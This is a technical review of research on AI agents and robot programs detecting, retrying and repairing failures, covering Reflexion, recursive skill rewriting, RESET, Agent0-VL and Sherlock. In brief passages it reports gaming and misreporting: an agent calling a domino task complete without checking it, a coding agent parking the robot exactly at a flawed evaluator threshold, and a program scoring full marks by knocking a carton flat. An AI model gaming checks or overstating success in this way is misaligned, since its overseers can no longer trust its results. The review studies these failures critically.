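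Even with better retries, a task can fail when every action succeeds. In one real run, Claude Code's program placed three dominoes without checking the distances between them, then reported the task complete. A check on each placement could have passed all three even if one domino would not hit the next. A task-level check has to test whether each domino will hit the next, so it depends on knowing what the task requires.

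### Correcting, retrying and supervising

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested older Anthropic models on a wider range of robots. In one task, which measured correction directly, the model ordered a simulated four-legged robot to turn, had to notice from the next camera image that the turn had fallen short, and then had to order the rest of the turn. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher on this task than Opus 4.6. But the score fell from 15% to 3% on a course with invisible walls, where the robot had to find another route without seeing what blocked it.

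Researchers drew a crosshair in the centre of the camera image from a real four-legged robot, and this cue could help or mislead Opus 4.6. In one run, the model detected that a hallway was drifting to the left of the crosshair and corrected the robot's direction. In another, it classified a small trash can to the left of the crosshair as out of the way, and the robot walked into the can and dragged it for a couple of metres.

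Newer models also improved more over repeated attempts. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, most models did about equally well on their first attempt, but the later Claude models then did better by revising their approach after failures. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception because its first attempts at the pendulum were better.

This learning had limits. In another task, models had to plan a robot's whole route from a map, without a camera. Practice runs helped all of them on a short L-shaped course, but on a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials even after 20 practice runs. In a test with a robot arm, removing most of the earlier history usually made little difference, which suggests the models were adapting mainly to the last few steps.

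The newer models also made better use of images. When the researchers replaced camera images with written descriptions, the older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 got slightly worse. The CaP-X finding that raw images hurt coding agents may therefore apply less to newer models.

Berman and colleagues had models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that controlled a simulated arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the supervising model accepted, edited or replaced it. On 40 tasks familiar to MolmoAct, every supervisor did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often.

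The likely reason is that when a supervisor wrongly rejects a movement, it substitutes one of its own, and these models were poor at moving the arm themselves. Without MolmoAct, even the best of them completed only 5.5% of the tasks. This kind of supervision helps only when the proposed movements are bad enough that the supervisor's replacements are better on average.

The researchers therefore added three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Some supervisors did help on these, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant portion of its attempts, though each model had only 36. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed MolmoAct about as closely as they had on the familiar tasks, so they were apparently not judging its proposals. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed it much less closely than before.

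VERITAS carries less of this risk because its validator can only choose among the robot model's own proposals. A wrong choice does little harm if the other proposals are also good, but the validator can't help when none of the proposals would work.

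## Turning a detected failure into a correction

When none of a robot's proposed movements would work, the agent has to come up with something new. An agent that detects a failure may still fail to correct it. The command-line agents that Luo and colleagues tested repaired only about half of the errors they flagged.

An agent can correct a failure at four levels. It can retry the action, perhaps with a small change. It can go back to an earlier point in the task and plan a different route from there. If the whole attempt has failed, it can write a lesson into its memory and start again. Or it can rewrite the program or skill behind the failure, which affects every later run. (Developers can also train a model to repair its own work.) A lesson or a rewrite can remove a cause of failure that a retry leaves in place, but a mistaken one does harm for longer.

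### Retrying and backtracking

Retrying the same movement makes sense if a robot failed through bad luck, such as an object slipping. If the robot has misjudged where the object is, the same movement will probably fail again.

*Embodied Turing Machines* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes robot programs that first respond to a failure by backtracking. When a grasp fails, the program locates the object again and tries a different grip. In 34% of episodes where something went wrong, the programs tried a new method, and in 12% they went on to complete the task. In another 42%, they stopped and reported the problem, mostly because they had no other method to try. Trying again corrected 48% of drops during carrying, but only 17% of missed or slipped grasps.

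An agent that detects a failure must still choose a new action. Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, tested whether an agent needs help from the environment to make that choice. Their agent, a fine-tuned vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, did simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. If the camera image did not change after an action, the software treated the action as failed. The model then sampled ten candidate actions, and the software executed the one the model considered most probable. If all ten repeated the failed action, the model instead marked the object's position in the image ten more times, in case it had aimed at the wrong spot.

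The researchers compared this with giving the agent extra feedback from the simulator after each failure. The table shows what percentage of the 429 tasks the agent completed.

| Recovery method | After fine-tuning | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.45 | 85.78 |
| Feedback from the simulator | 85.78 | 85.78 |
| Sampling from the model | 85.78 | 86.48 |

Sampling matched the simulator's feedback with one model and beat it by three tasks with the other. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the two methods look about equally good here.

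The experiment suggests that once a simple failure has been detected, a model trained to predict and recognize the effects of actions may not need a further hint to choose its next action. The agent still needed feedback from the environment, because it detected the failure from an unchanged image. If it had picked up the wrong cup, the image would have changed and the recovery step would not have started. The model had also trained on records of which actions succeed and fail in the simulator, many of them from random exploration. Without the training on predicting and recognizing the effects of actions, success fell by 9.3 points. An expert plan handled the navigation.

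### Reflexion: a lesson for the next attempt

Some failures become clear only when the attempt is over. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced the standard way of carrying something over to the next attempt without changing the model's weights:

1. A language model, the actor, attempts the task and produces a trajectory.
2. An evaluator scores the trajectory. Depending on the task, this is an answer key, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another language model.
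3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The software adds this note to memory, resets the environment and starts the actor again with the notes in its prompt. Memory usually holds the last one to three notes.

One task in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, the agent reached desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp. It took the mug but overlooked the lamp, moved to a second desk and tried twice to use a lamp that was not there. Afterwards it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

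The note was only partly right. The agent again picked up the mug first on the second attempt, so the order made no difference. It succeeded because it now knew where the lamp was.

With Reflexion, an agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over several attempts, while the same agent without notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On an online shopping task, the agent had not improved after four attempts, and its notes were unhelpful. These results are dated, since they come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that time.

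A smaller experiment measured the effects of the notes and the tests, separately and together. On 50 hard Rust programming exercises, GPT-4 solved 60% with neither. It also solved 60% when it ran its own tests but wrote no notes. With notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and introduced errors by continuing to edit it. With both, it solved 68%, four more exercises than with neither.

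Reflexion was also limited by the weaknesses of its evaluator. It scored 77% on MBPP, another set of Python exercises, below GPT-4's 80%. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval. When the agent accepts a wrong program, it stops without writing a note.

### When the lesson is wrong

When a failed attempt returns only "fail", the agent has to guess the cause. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. On 50 tasks, the agent wrote at least one note after a failed attempt. In 16 of those tasks, at least half of the later notes were near copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 notes named the object the task was about. When told to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, for example, the agent wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave, even though the correct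 instruction appeared at the start of every attempt.

The researchers reran the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before each attempt to find out whether the notes had caused the failures. On the first attempt, the agent solved two tasks that had previously taken it seven and eight attempts. It still couldn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so bad notes were at most part of the problem on those tasks.

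The researchers then had software list the actions that had produced the game's "Nothing happens" response, so the model did not have to work out what had failed. The share of notes that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. The new prompt also restated the task, which could account for much of the improvement in naming. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time even with ordinary Reflexion, so this mistake may be limited to older models.

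A lesson that was true when the agent learned it can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on software that had changed since an earlier task. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded in 46% of runs. When they were given a hand-written history of that task instead, they succeeded in 88% of runs if the history ended with reading back what the software had stored, and in 58% if it left out that check. The agents were largely copying the procedure, since they read back their own first change in 84% of runs when the history included the check and in 17% when it didn't. A record of how to check the work may therefore stay useful longer than a record of which command worked.

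The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes another safeguard, which requires an agent to cite specific past events for each lesson it stores. This should prevent baseless lessons, though the agent can still be wrong about what caused those events.

### 123 rounds of rewriting a robot's skills

If an agent rewrites a robot's software, each improvement should become the starting point for the next. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, tried this for 123 rounds over several weeks. A simulated mobile robot had to move mustard and mayonnaise from a kitchen counter to the top shelf of a fridge, after moving anything already there to another shelf. The task required about fifteen steps, and the robot never succeeded in 486 completed attempts.

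In each round, the robot ran its current program, and an evaluator with access to the simulator's exact state judged every step. A coding agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, received the failures with camera images and proposed changes to the robot's skills. It could also request an outside model, which another agent would find and install. Software tested each change by replaying the recorded failure, then comparing the old and new versions on fresh scenes and on a task the coding agent never saw. People could repair the harness (the evaluators, tests, memory and description of the robot) but could not write any of the robot's code.

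The agent made 847 attempts at a change, and 57 changes passed, 51 of which concerned perception. The robot did little better on two simpler tasks that Wang added later. It never put an object in a cabinet in 256 attempts, and it got one into the sink in 14 of 230. Nine of those 14 included failed steps, and most of the 14 were accidents in which the robot let go of an object and it fell in.

According to Wang, a change improves the robot only if the agent receives a correct description of the failure, a fix lies within what the agent is allowed to change, and the test can distinguish a better version from a worse one. Ordinary software mostly meets these conditions without extra work, because a failing test shows what went wrong, the fix is in the code, and anyone can easily rerun the test.

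All three eventually held for one problem. The condiments started out of view, and the robot kept choosing similar objects that it could see. At first the evaluator reported the wrong cause, and the agent kept adjusting how the robot ranked these objects. After people corrected the evaluator so that it reported that no camera showed the target, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and wrote a skill for looking around. Wang reports that these failures then disappeared, but the round-by-round record still lists "target not in view" many times after that, including in the last round.

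The agent had no good way to fix the robot's failure to identify the top shelf of a fridge. The robot's segmentation model could find shelves but not determine which one was on top, and a second model marked several shelves at once. The agent could only write code, so it tried to define "top" with geometric rules, and the skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts at one version of the problem, its changes always fixed one of the two recorded scenes and never the other. Another fix passed every test in round 36, but the problem returned when the robot began to view the fridge from different positions.

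In three of the four fridge scenes, the robot failed to find the shelf in every one of the last 21 rounds. After a person suggested using a vision-language model, the agents installed several, but no skill ever called them. Wang tried a small vision-language model on four recorded images, and it identified the top shelf correctly in all four. The coding agent ran on a model that accepts images, but the robot could not call that model while it worked.

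The robot failed to reach objects because the evaluator wrongly counted any object within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm as reachable. The coding agent wrote a skill that parked the robot at almost exactly that distance, and 276 recorded successes fell between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. The grasps that followed could not reach. The description of the robot also omitted its torso lift, which the robot needed to reach the top shelf. The agent reported 34 times that it lacked information about the robot's moving parts.

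The tests did not reliably separate good changes from bad ones. A change had to fix 60% of the recorded failures, so when only two were recorded, it had to fix both. Yet in rounds 40 to 65, 22 changes passed even though they neither won nor lost against the old version on any fresh scene. When the researcher reran 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions had given different results, 16 of the differences did not recur.

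Errors in the agent's recorded history also contributed. The software treated 88 proposals that contained requests for outside models as finished code, tested them, and recorded them as failures. The coding agent later declined 15 times to work on the shelf problem because its history showed that it had already made the request.

People made 113 repairs to the harness during the run, about two for every change that passed. There was only one run, in one simulated kitchen, with no comparison group, and the models, tests and tasks changed during it. The records are good evidence of how individual failures arose, but not of how much each one mattered or whether the robot would have succeeded with all of them fixed.

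### Why one better step changes so little

Part of the trouble is arithmetic. Let $p_j$ be the probability that step $j$ succeeds, given that all earlier steps did. The probability of completing a task with $m$ steps is

$$S = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j.$$

If each of fifteen steps has a 0.9 probability of success, the whole task has a probability of 0.21. Making one step perfect raises this only to 0.23. If any step has a probability of zero, so does the whole task. The fridge task came close to this in the scenes where the robot never found the shelf.

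If a change raises the probability of step $j$ by $\Delta p_j$ and leaves the others alone, then

$$\Delta S = \Bigl(\prod_{i<j} p_i\Bigr)\,\Delta p_j\,\Bigl(\prod_{i>j} p_i\Bigr).$$

The first factor is the chance of reaching the step, which also limits how much the agent can learn about that step. In the second half of Wang's run, 57% of the fridge attempts failed at the first step and only 0.9% got past the fifth. The agent therefore had few failures to learn from at late steps and few chances to test a fix there. In round 118, a new grasping skill won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the next 60 attempts at the three tasks all failed.

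Correcting failures during the task has a much larger effect, because it improves every step. Suppose the robot detects a share $d$ of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success as before. Each step then succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)\,d\,p$. With $p = 0.9$ and perfect detection, this is 0.99, and all fifteen steps succeed 86% of the time. With $d = 0.61$, the terminal agents' error detection rate, they all succeed 50% of the time. But if retries recover only 2 failures in 32, as automatic retries of failed grasps did in tests by Bai and colleagues, they all succeed 23% of the time, no better than if a single step were made perfect. The calculation also assumes that a failed step leaves the scene undamaged.

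### Two systems with lasting gains

Hu and colleagues also had coding agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite robot programs, and their programs kept improving. The programs share a library of code and run without any AI model during the task. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for two-armed robots, the programs succeeded in 70.2% of runs, compared with 31.4% for the next best system on the leaderboard.

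Without a ready-made benchmark, *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a scene in a simulator from one successful demonstration on a real robot. It checks the copy by replaying the recorded movements in the simulator and comparing the objects' outlines with those in the real images. A coding agent then practises in the copy and revises its program.

| | Wang | Hu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
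|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | one with about 15 steps, later two simpler ones | 42 two-armed tasks | 8 tabletop tasks |
| Where the agent finds failures | the same four scenes per task | development layouts | 20 practice layouts per task |
| What a change must do | fix recorded failures, then pass on fresh scenes | complete the task more often on validation layouts, by a set margin | complete the task more often on 20 other layouts |
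| Final test | the target task in every round | 150 runs per task on new layouts | 50 new layouts per task |
| Success | 0% on the target task | 70% | 97% in simulation, 80% on real robots |

The acceptance tests differ most clearly in how they handle chance. Hu and colleagues write $J(\theta; V)$ for the number of successes of program $\theta$ on the validation layouts $V$, and accept a change $\Delta$ only if

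$$J(\theta+\Delta; V) \ge J(\theta; V) + \epsilon.$$

Repeated runs of the same program differed by one to three successes, so the margin $\epsilon$ was set at four. New features in the shared library are off by default, so a change for one task doesn't affect the others. Overall success rose with every update to the finished library, from 66.5% to 70.2%. On standard layouts, success was 76.7% in validation and 74.9% in the final test, so the programs had not just adapted to the layouts used to select them. Success on individual tasks could still fall after an update. For sweeping blocks, it rose from 0% to 60% in validation, then dropped to 50% at the next update.

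Sun and colleagues tested what their rule contributed on two tasks that both started at a 0% success rate. With the full method, the robot reached 100% on handing over a mug and placing it in a box, and 98% on opening a drawer and putting an object inside. When the agent could keep revisions without testing them on separate layouts, the mug task still reached 100%, but the drawer task stayed at 0%. When the agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and not which step had failed, the mug task reached 12% and the drawer task stayed at 0%. These results support Wang's conditions about describing failures and testing changes, though two tasks are limited evidence.

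A stricter test would probably not have helped with the fridge task. Both successful systems count completed tasks, and no version of the fridge program completed one, so their rules would have rejected every change. Such rules work only where a single revision can raise the success rate above zero. RoboDojo's tasks were also easier to perceive, because it publishes object shapes and camera positions, and Hu and colleagues' programs depend on both. Even so, their robot never fully organized a table, although it earned about half the available progress points. Success also fell from 78% to 52% on the tasks with the highest step limits.

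The programs from *RESET* also worked on four real robots, succeeding in 223 of 280 trials. One of the robots, a humanoid, succeeded in only 13 of 40. Most of its failures probably came from its body shifting whenever its arms moved, which the practice scenes did not include.

Its evaluators could also accept faulty programs. With the criterion "carton on box", a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100%, but it scored 0% when the criterion required the carton to stand upright. A person therefore confirmed each criterion once, after which it stayed fixed and hidden from the robot's program. In another test, the researchers deliberately placed the simulated table 2 cm too low. The first program for stacking cups happened to release them at the right height for that table and succeeded in 98% of practice runs, so the agent found nothing to correct. On a table at the right height, the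 programs from three such practice runs succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time.

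## Training one model to solve, check and repair

Training can make a model better at finding and repairing its own mistakes, whereas the coding agents that rewrote robot programs did not change themselves. In *Agent0-VL*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a single vision-language model to solve problems about images, judge each step of its solutions, and redo the steps it was unsure of. The model's judgements also supplied much of the reward during training. Outside signals entered the training in several places, although the researchers describe the method as improvement with no external reward.

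### Solving, judging and redoing a step

Most of the problems involve mathematics with diagrams, and others involve charts or photographs. The model can run Python code, crop an image or read the text in it. Its instructions determine which of three roles it plays.

As the "Solver", the model reasons in steps and calls tools. As the "Verifier", it reviews each step, can also call tools, and returns a score from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right), a confidence from 0 to 1, and a critique of at most two sentences. In the repair role, it either proposes the smallest change that would fix a step or declines to change it. The Solver then redoes the step.

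In one geometry problem, the Solver misread which line segment was the "blind spot" and got the wrong answer. The Verifier used a tool to find the faulty step, the repair corrected the misreading, and the Solver continued from there to the right answer.

Liu and colleagues gave the Verifier tools because a model that judges from text alone may reward an answer that reads well but contradicts the image. Tools help most with calculation and less with perception, because a tool works on whatever input the model gives it. If the model misreads a length of 8 as 6 both when solving and when checking, the Verifier's Python calculation will match the wrong area.

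### The reward for one step

The reward for step $t$ starts with three terms:

$$r_{\text{proc},t} = \lambda\, r(\text{tool}_t) + \text{score}_t \cdot \text{conf}_t - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^V \,\|\, \pi^E).$$

In the first term, $r(\text{tool}_t)$ is the rating of the tool result, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The second term multiplies the Verifier's score by its confidence. In the third term, $\beta$ weights the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. $\pi^V$ is the model's behaviour as Verifier. The paper never defines $\pi^E$, but it describes the third term as keeping the two roles aligned.

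A "repair gate" then turns the confidence into a number between 0 and 1:

$$g_t = \sigma\bigl(\kappa(\tau - \text{conf}_t)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the confidence at which the gate is half open, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply it opens below that. The final reward for the step subtracts a repair cost $C_t$, which discourages needless repairs:

$$r_t = r_{\text{proc},t} - g_t\, C_t.$$

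The gate in this formula changes gradually with confidence, but the training algorithm repairs any step whose confidence is below $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.7 and the repair penalty to 0.05, and did not publish a value for $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ were 10, the gate would be 0.88 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.12 at a confidence of 0.9.

The table applies these values to four invented steps, leaving out the tool and divergence terms.

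| Step and verdict | Score | Confidence | Gate | Reward | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, approved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.80 | no |
| Wrong, approved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.80 | no |
| Wrong, rejected with doubt | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.44 | yes |
| Wrong, rejected firmly | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 | −0.73 | no |

When the Verifier approves a wrong step with high confidence, that step earns the same reward as a correct one, and nothing triggers a repair. Because training reinforces whatever earned the reward, this false acceptance of a single step can make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

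The formula's second oddity is that the gate depends on confidence, not on the score, so a step that the Verifier firmly rejects is not repaired either. The Verifier's instructions partly prevent this by allowing high confidence only when the tool result and the text agree. A contradiction should therefore lower the confidence and open the gate, but the lower confidence also shrinks the penalty, from −0.73 to −0.44 in the example.

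### From step rewards to new weights

The return for a whole attempt combines the step rewards with a reward for the outcome:

$$G = \alpha\, r_{\text{out}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t.$$

$T$ is the number of steps, $\alpha$ is the weight of the outcome reward $r_{\text{out}}$, and the discount $\gamma$ can make later steps count for less.

To learn from these returns, the researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect, so that training can reinforce attempts that do better than expected. GRPO does without that model. It samples a group of $N$ attempts at the same problem and uses their average as the expectation, which takes much less computation. Each attempt gets an advantage:

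$$A_i = \frac{G_i - \text{mean}(G_1, \dots, G_N)}{\text{std}(G_1, \dots, G_N) + \varepsilon},$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If four attempts have returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\, A_i\bigr) + \beta_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}).$$

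The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Minimising the expression makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further than $\delta$ from 1 in the favoured direction, and the last term, with weight $\beta_{\text{KL}}$, penalises divergence from the old model $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

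GRPO subtracts the average return, so a lenient Verifier that adds the same amount to every attempt's return doesn't change the advantages. The Verifier does harm when it scores wrong attempts higher than right ones. Suppose one attempt reaches the right answer in two steps that earn 0.4 each because the Verifier has low confidence in them, and another reaches a wrong answer in two steps that earn 0.8 each. Without an outcome reward, training reinforces the wrong attempt and discourages the right one. The return adds up the step rewards, so an attempt can also gain by containing more approved steps.

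The roles share one set of weights, so each update can change the Verifier along with the Solver. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that rewards from a model's own outputs can become less accurate as training goes on. An outcome reward based on known answers would limit the damage, so the source of $r_{\text{out}}$ is important.

### Where outside help came in

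The model was first trained to imitate about 200,000 worked solutions from GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about ten times the size of the model being trained. Some solutions showed how to judge a step and repair it. Another model filtered out solutions whose reasoning, tool results and answers were inconsistent, and people reviewed about 10,000 samples.

The model then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. According to the appendix, this stage used "externally defined correctness signals" for two passes over the data, to stabilise the model's exploration and use of tools. The model's own verdicts supplied the reward only in the next stage.

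Neither the main text nor the appendix defines the outcome term, $r_{\text{out}}$. The appendix describes the last stage as "driven purely by internal process rewards", which would mean that $r_{\text{out}}$ was switched off or was itself one of the model's judgements. Yet the published algorithm includes $r_{\text{out}}$ in every return. If it was computed by comparing the final answer with an answer key, the last stage also had an external reward. The code might clarify this, but Liu and colleagues' project page still listed it as "coming soon" in March 2026.

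The claim that the method uses no external reward can therefore apply only to the last stage, and the paper does not establish it even for that stage. The version of *Agent0-VL* presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 still describes the method as working without human annotation or external reward models.

### What the training achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and tested it on seven benchmarks of visual reasoning. Its average score rose from 58.3 to 65.6, a gain of 7.3 percentage points, reported as a relative gain of 12.5%. A version of the original model fine-tuned to use tools, without the rest of the method, scored 59.5. The method also raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 70.3 to 74.6.

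Four of the seven benchmarks also supplied training problems, and the paper does not describe removing the test questions from the training set. Any overlap doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though, since the average gain was 7.0 points on those four benchmarks and 7.5 points on the other three.

Over three rounds of training, the average score on a slightly different set of eight benchmarks rose from 57.3 to 60.5, then to 63.6 and 65.5. The paper's text gives relative gains of 5.2%, 4.0% and 2.8%, which don't quite match its table. The researchers call the improvement steady, but it slowed from 3.1 points in the second round to 1.9 in the third, and three rounds are too few to tell whether it would have continued.

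They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Mathematics (average of four) | HallusionBench | ChartQA | MME-Real | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.4 | 72.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 | 61.1 |
| Without repair | 57.5 | 71.6 | 86.1 | 64.1 | 57.9 |
| Without tools | 53.1 | 67.5 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| Imitation only | 51.8 | 65.8 | 85.4 | 60.5 | 52.5 |
| Original model | 50.3 | 65.0 | 83.5 | 58.3 | 50.6 |

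Removing repair lowered the average over the five columns by 1.8 points, removing tools lowered it by 4.5, and removing reinforcement learning lowered it by 6.0. Tools mattered most in mathematics and on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, and least on ChartQA, whose questions are about charts. The version without tools had none for either solving or judging, so the comparison doesn't show which use mattered more.

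The "imitation only" version leaves out all reinforcement learning, including the part that used external correctness signals, so its 6-point deficit does not isolate what the model gained from judging itself. A version that stopped just before the last stage would have isolated that gain, but the researchers did not report one. The best available evidence is the 5-point rise between the first and third rounds, since according to the appendix the external signals had ended before those rounds began, though this evidence also depends on what $r_{\text{out}}$ was.

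In another test, the trained Verifier judged other models' work. Five models each made eight attempts per problem, and the Verifier picked the best. Average scores rose by 3.6 to 4.7 points, and the Verifier chose better than an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. So some of what the model had learned about judging carried over to other models' solutions. The researchers did not report how often it approved its own wrong steps.

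### Sherlock: agreement as the training signal

In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) trained a model to correct itself without tools or scores for individual steps. They first tested whether existing vision-language models that write out their reasoning could correct themselves. In one experiment, a language model introduced an error into a step in the first half of a solution, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing.

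The models seldom showed signs of detecting the error. On MathVista, a set of 1,000 problems about images, LLaVA-CoT wrote a word such as "wait" or "however" after the error in 104 cases, and only 27.9% of those ended in the right answer. VL-Rethinker, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 94 cases, and 63.8% of those ended in the right answer. Asking the models to review a finished answer did not help, with or without another model's critique.

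The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters, in three stages. The first used pairs of answers to the same question $x$: a good one $y^+$ from an annotated dataset, and a worse one $y^-$ from a partly trained model. Training minimised the average of

$$-\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x, y^-),$$

so the model learned both to answer the question and to improve on a poor answer.

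The second stage taught the model to revise only the faulty part of a solution. Software cut a good solution at a random step, added noise to the image, and had the model continue from there. This produced a solution with a sound beginning and usually a worse ending. The model then trained to prefer the original ending, and to leave good solutions unchanged. The two stages together used 20,000 annotated examples.

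The third stage had no annotated answers. For each of 5,000 new questions, the model wrote an answer and revised it three times. If all three revisions gave the same final answer, the last revision became the preferred solution. It was a pseudolabel, meaning an answer treated as correct for training although no human or program had established it. The rejected solution was the model's first attempt with its ending made worse by image noise. The researchers did this twice, with these average scores on eight benchmarks:

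| Model | First answer | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | – |
| After stage 1 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| After stage 2 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| After stage 3, first round | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| After stage 3, second round | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the annotated examples. The stage without them added about one point, and the gain from revising an answer rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 points. Agreement is also a flawed signal, because all three revisions can agree while repeating the same mistake.

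The study included the comparison with majority voting that Huang and colleagues had asked for. Three revisions scored 65.4, slightly above the 65.1 from a majority vote over eight answers, and took about half as long.

Learning to correct answers also improved the model's first answers. With the same 20,000 examples, adding the correction term to ordinary training raised their score from 62.0 to 62.8. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a related benefit for text from training a model to judge whether its own solutions are right. A program rewards each judgement that matches the reference answer, so approving a wrong solution earns nothing, whereas in Agent0-VL it can earn nearly the full reward.

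On MathVista, a separate validator improved Sherlock further. Three revisions alone raised accuracy from 52.0% to 54.0%. When another model critiqued each answer and stopped the process once it judged one correct, accuracy reached 55.9% and computing time fell by about a third. But in a test on all eight benchmarks, critiques from two weaker models lowered the average by about a point, while those from a stronger model raised it by 0.8 points.

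### Learning which search results to trust

Reasoning alone cannot answer a question about a picture if the answer depends on a fact that neither the picture nor the model contains. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search the web for such facts and judge what it found. The researchers, from Amazon and the University of Washington, presented the work at ECCV, a computer vision conference.

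In their main example, the agent must find how many days the eggs of a bird in an image take to hatch. It searches with the image, identifies a pied crow, and then searches for the incubation period. It marks each result 1 if useful and 0 if not, and answers 18–19 days. An agent without this training misidentifies the bird as a collared crow and answers 15. Bad results are common in this setting. Sathish and colleagues found that software could not read some pages, while others contained only a cookie notice or login screen, or had little to do with the query.

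During training, GPT-5 received the same results together with the right answer, and labelled which queries and results were useful. The agent earned more reward the better its own labels matched. The reward for an attempt was

$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{acc}} \cdot r_{\text{aware}} \cdot r_{\text{count}} \cdot r_{\text{query}} \cdot r_{\text{result}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{format}}.$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the weight given to correct formatting, and the other terms are:

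- $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{aware}}$ falls to 0.1 if the agent searches when the untrained model could already answer the question.
- $r_{\text{count}}$ is the share of the requested search queries that are distinct and usable.
- $r_{\text{query}}$ and $r_{\text{result}}$ measure agreement with GPT-5 about queries and search results.

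In the bird example, one training attempt had three usable queries out of four and matched GPT-5 on one of three results. With the other factors at 1, the product is 3/4 × 1/3, or 0.25, so the attempt earned a quarter of the reward available for a right answer. A wrong answer would have earned nothing apart from the formatting term, however well the agent had judged its results. Agent0-VL's return is a sum, but Sathish and colleagues multiplied their terms after finding that a sum was easier to exploit because it gave partial credit for wrong answers.

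Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on 5,000 questions with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. The table compares versions of the training on two benchmarks, giving the percentage of questions the agent answered correctly and the percentage on which it searched.

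| Version | FVQA: correct | Searched | InfoSeek: correct | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with an improved prompt | 56.4 | 80.3 | 55.1 | 59.7 |
| Query labels, no penalty for needless search | 57.7 | 97.6 | 58.2 | 98.0 |
| Language model as judge of answers | 58.1 | 36.7 | 58.0 | 50.6 |
| Penalty for needless search | 59.9 | 80.3 | 57.0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5 filtering queries and results at run time | 60.6 | 80.3 | 58.3 | 85.2 |
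| Agent judges its own results | 64.2 | 61.3 | 64.7 | 59.2 |

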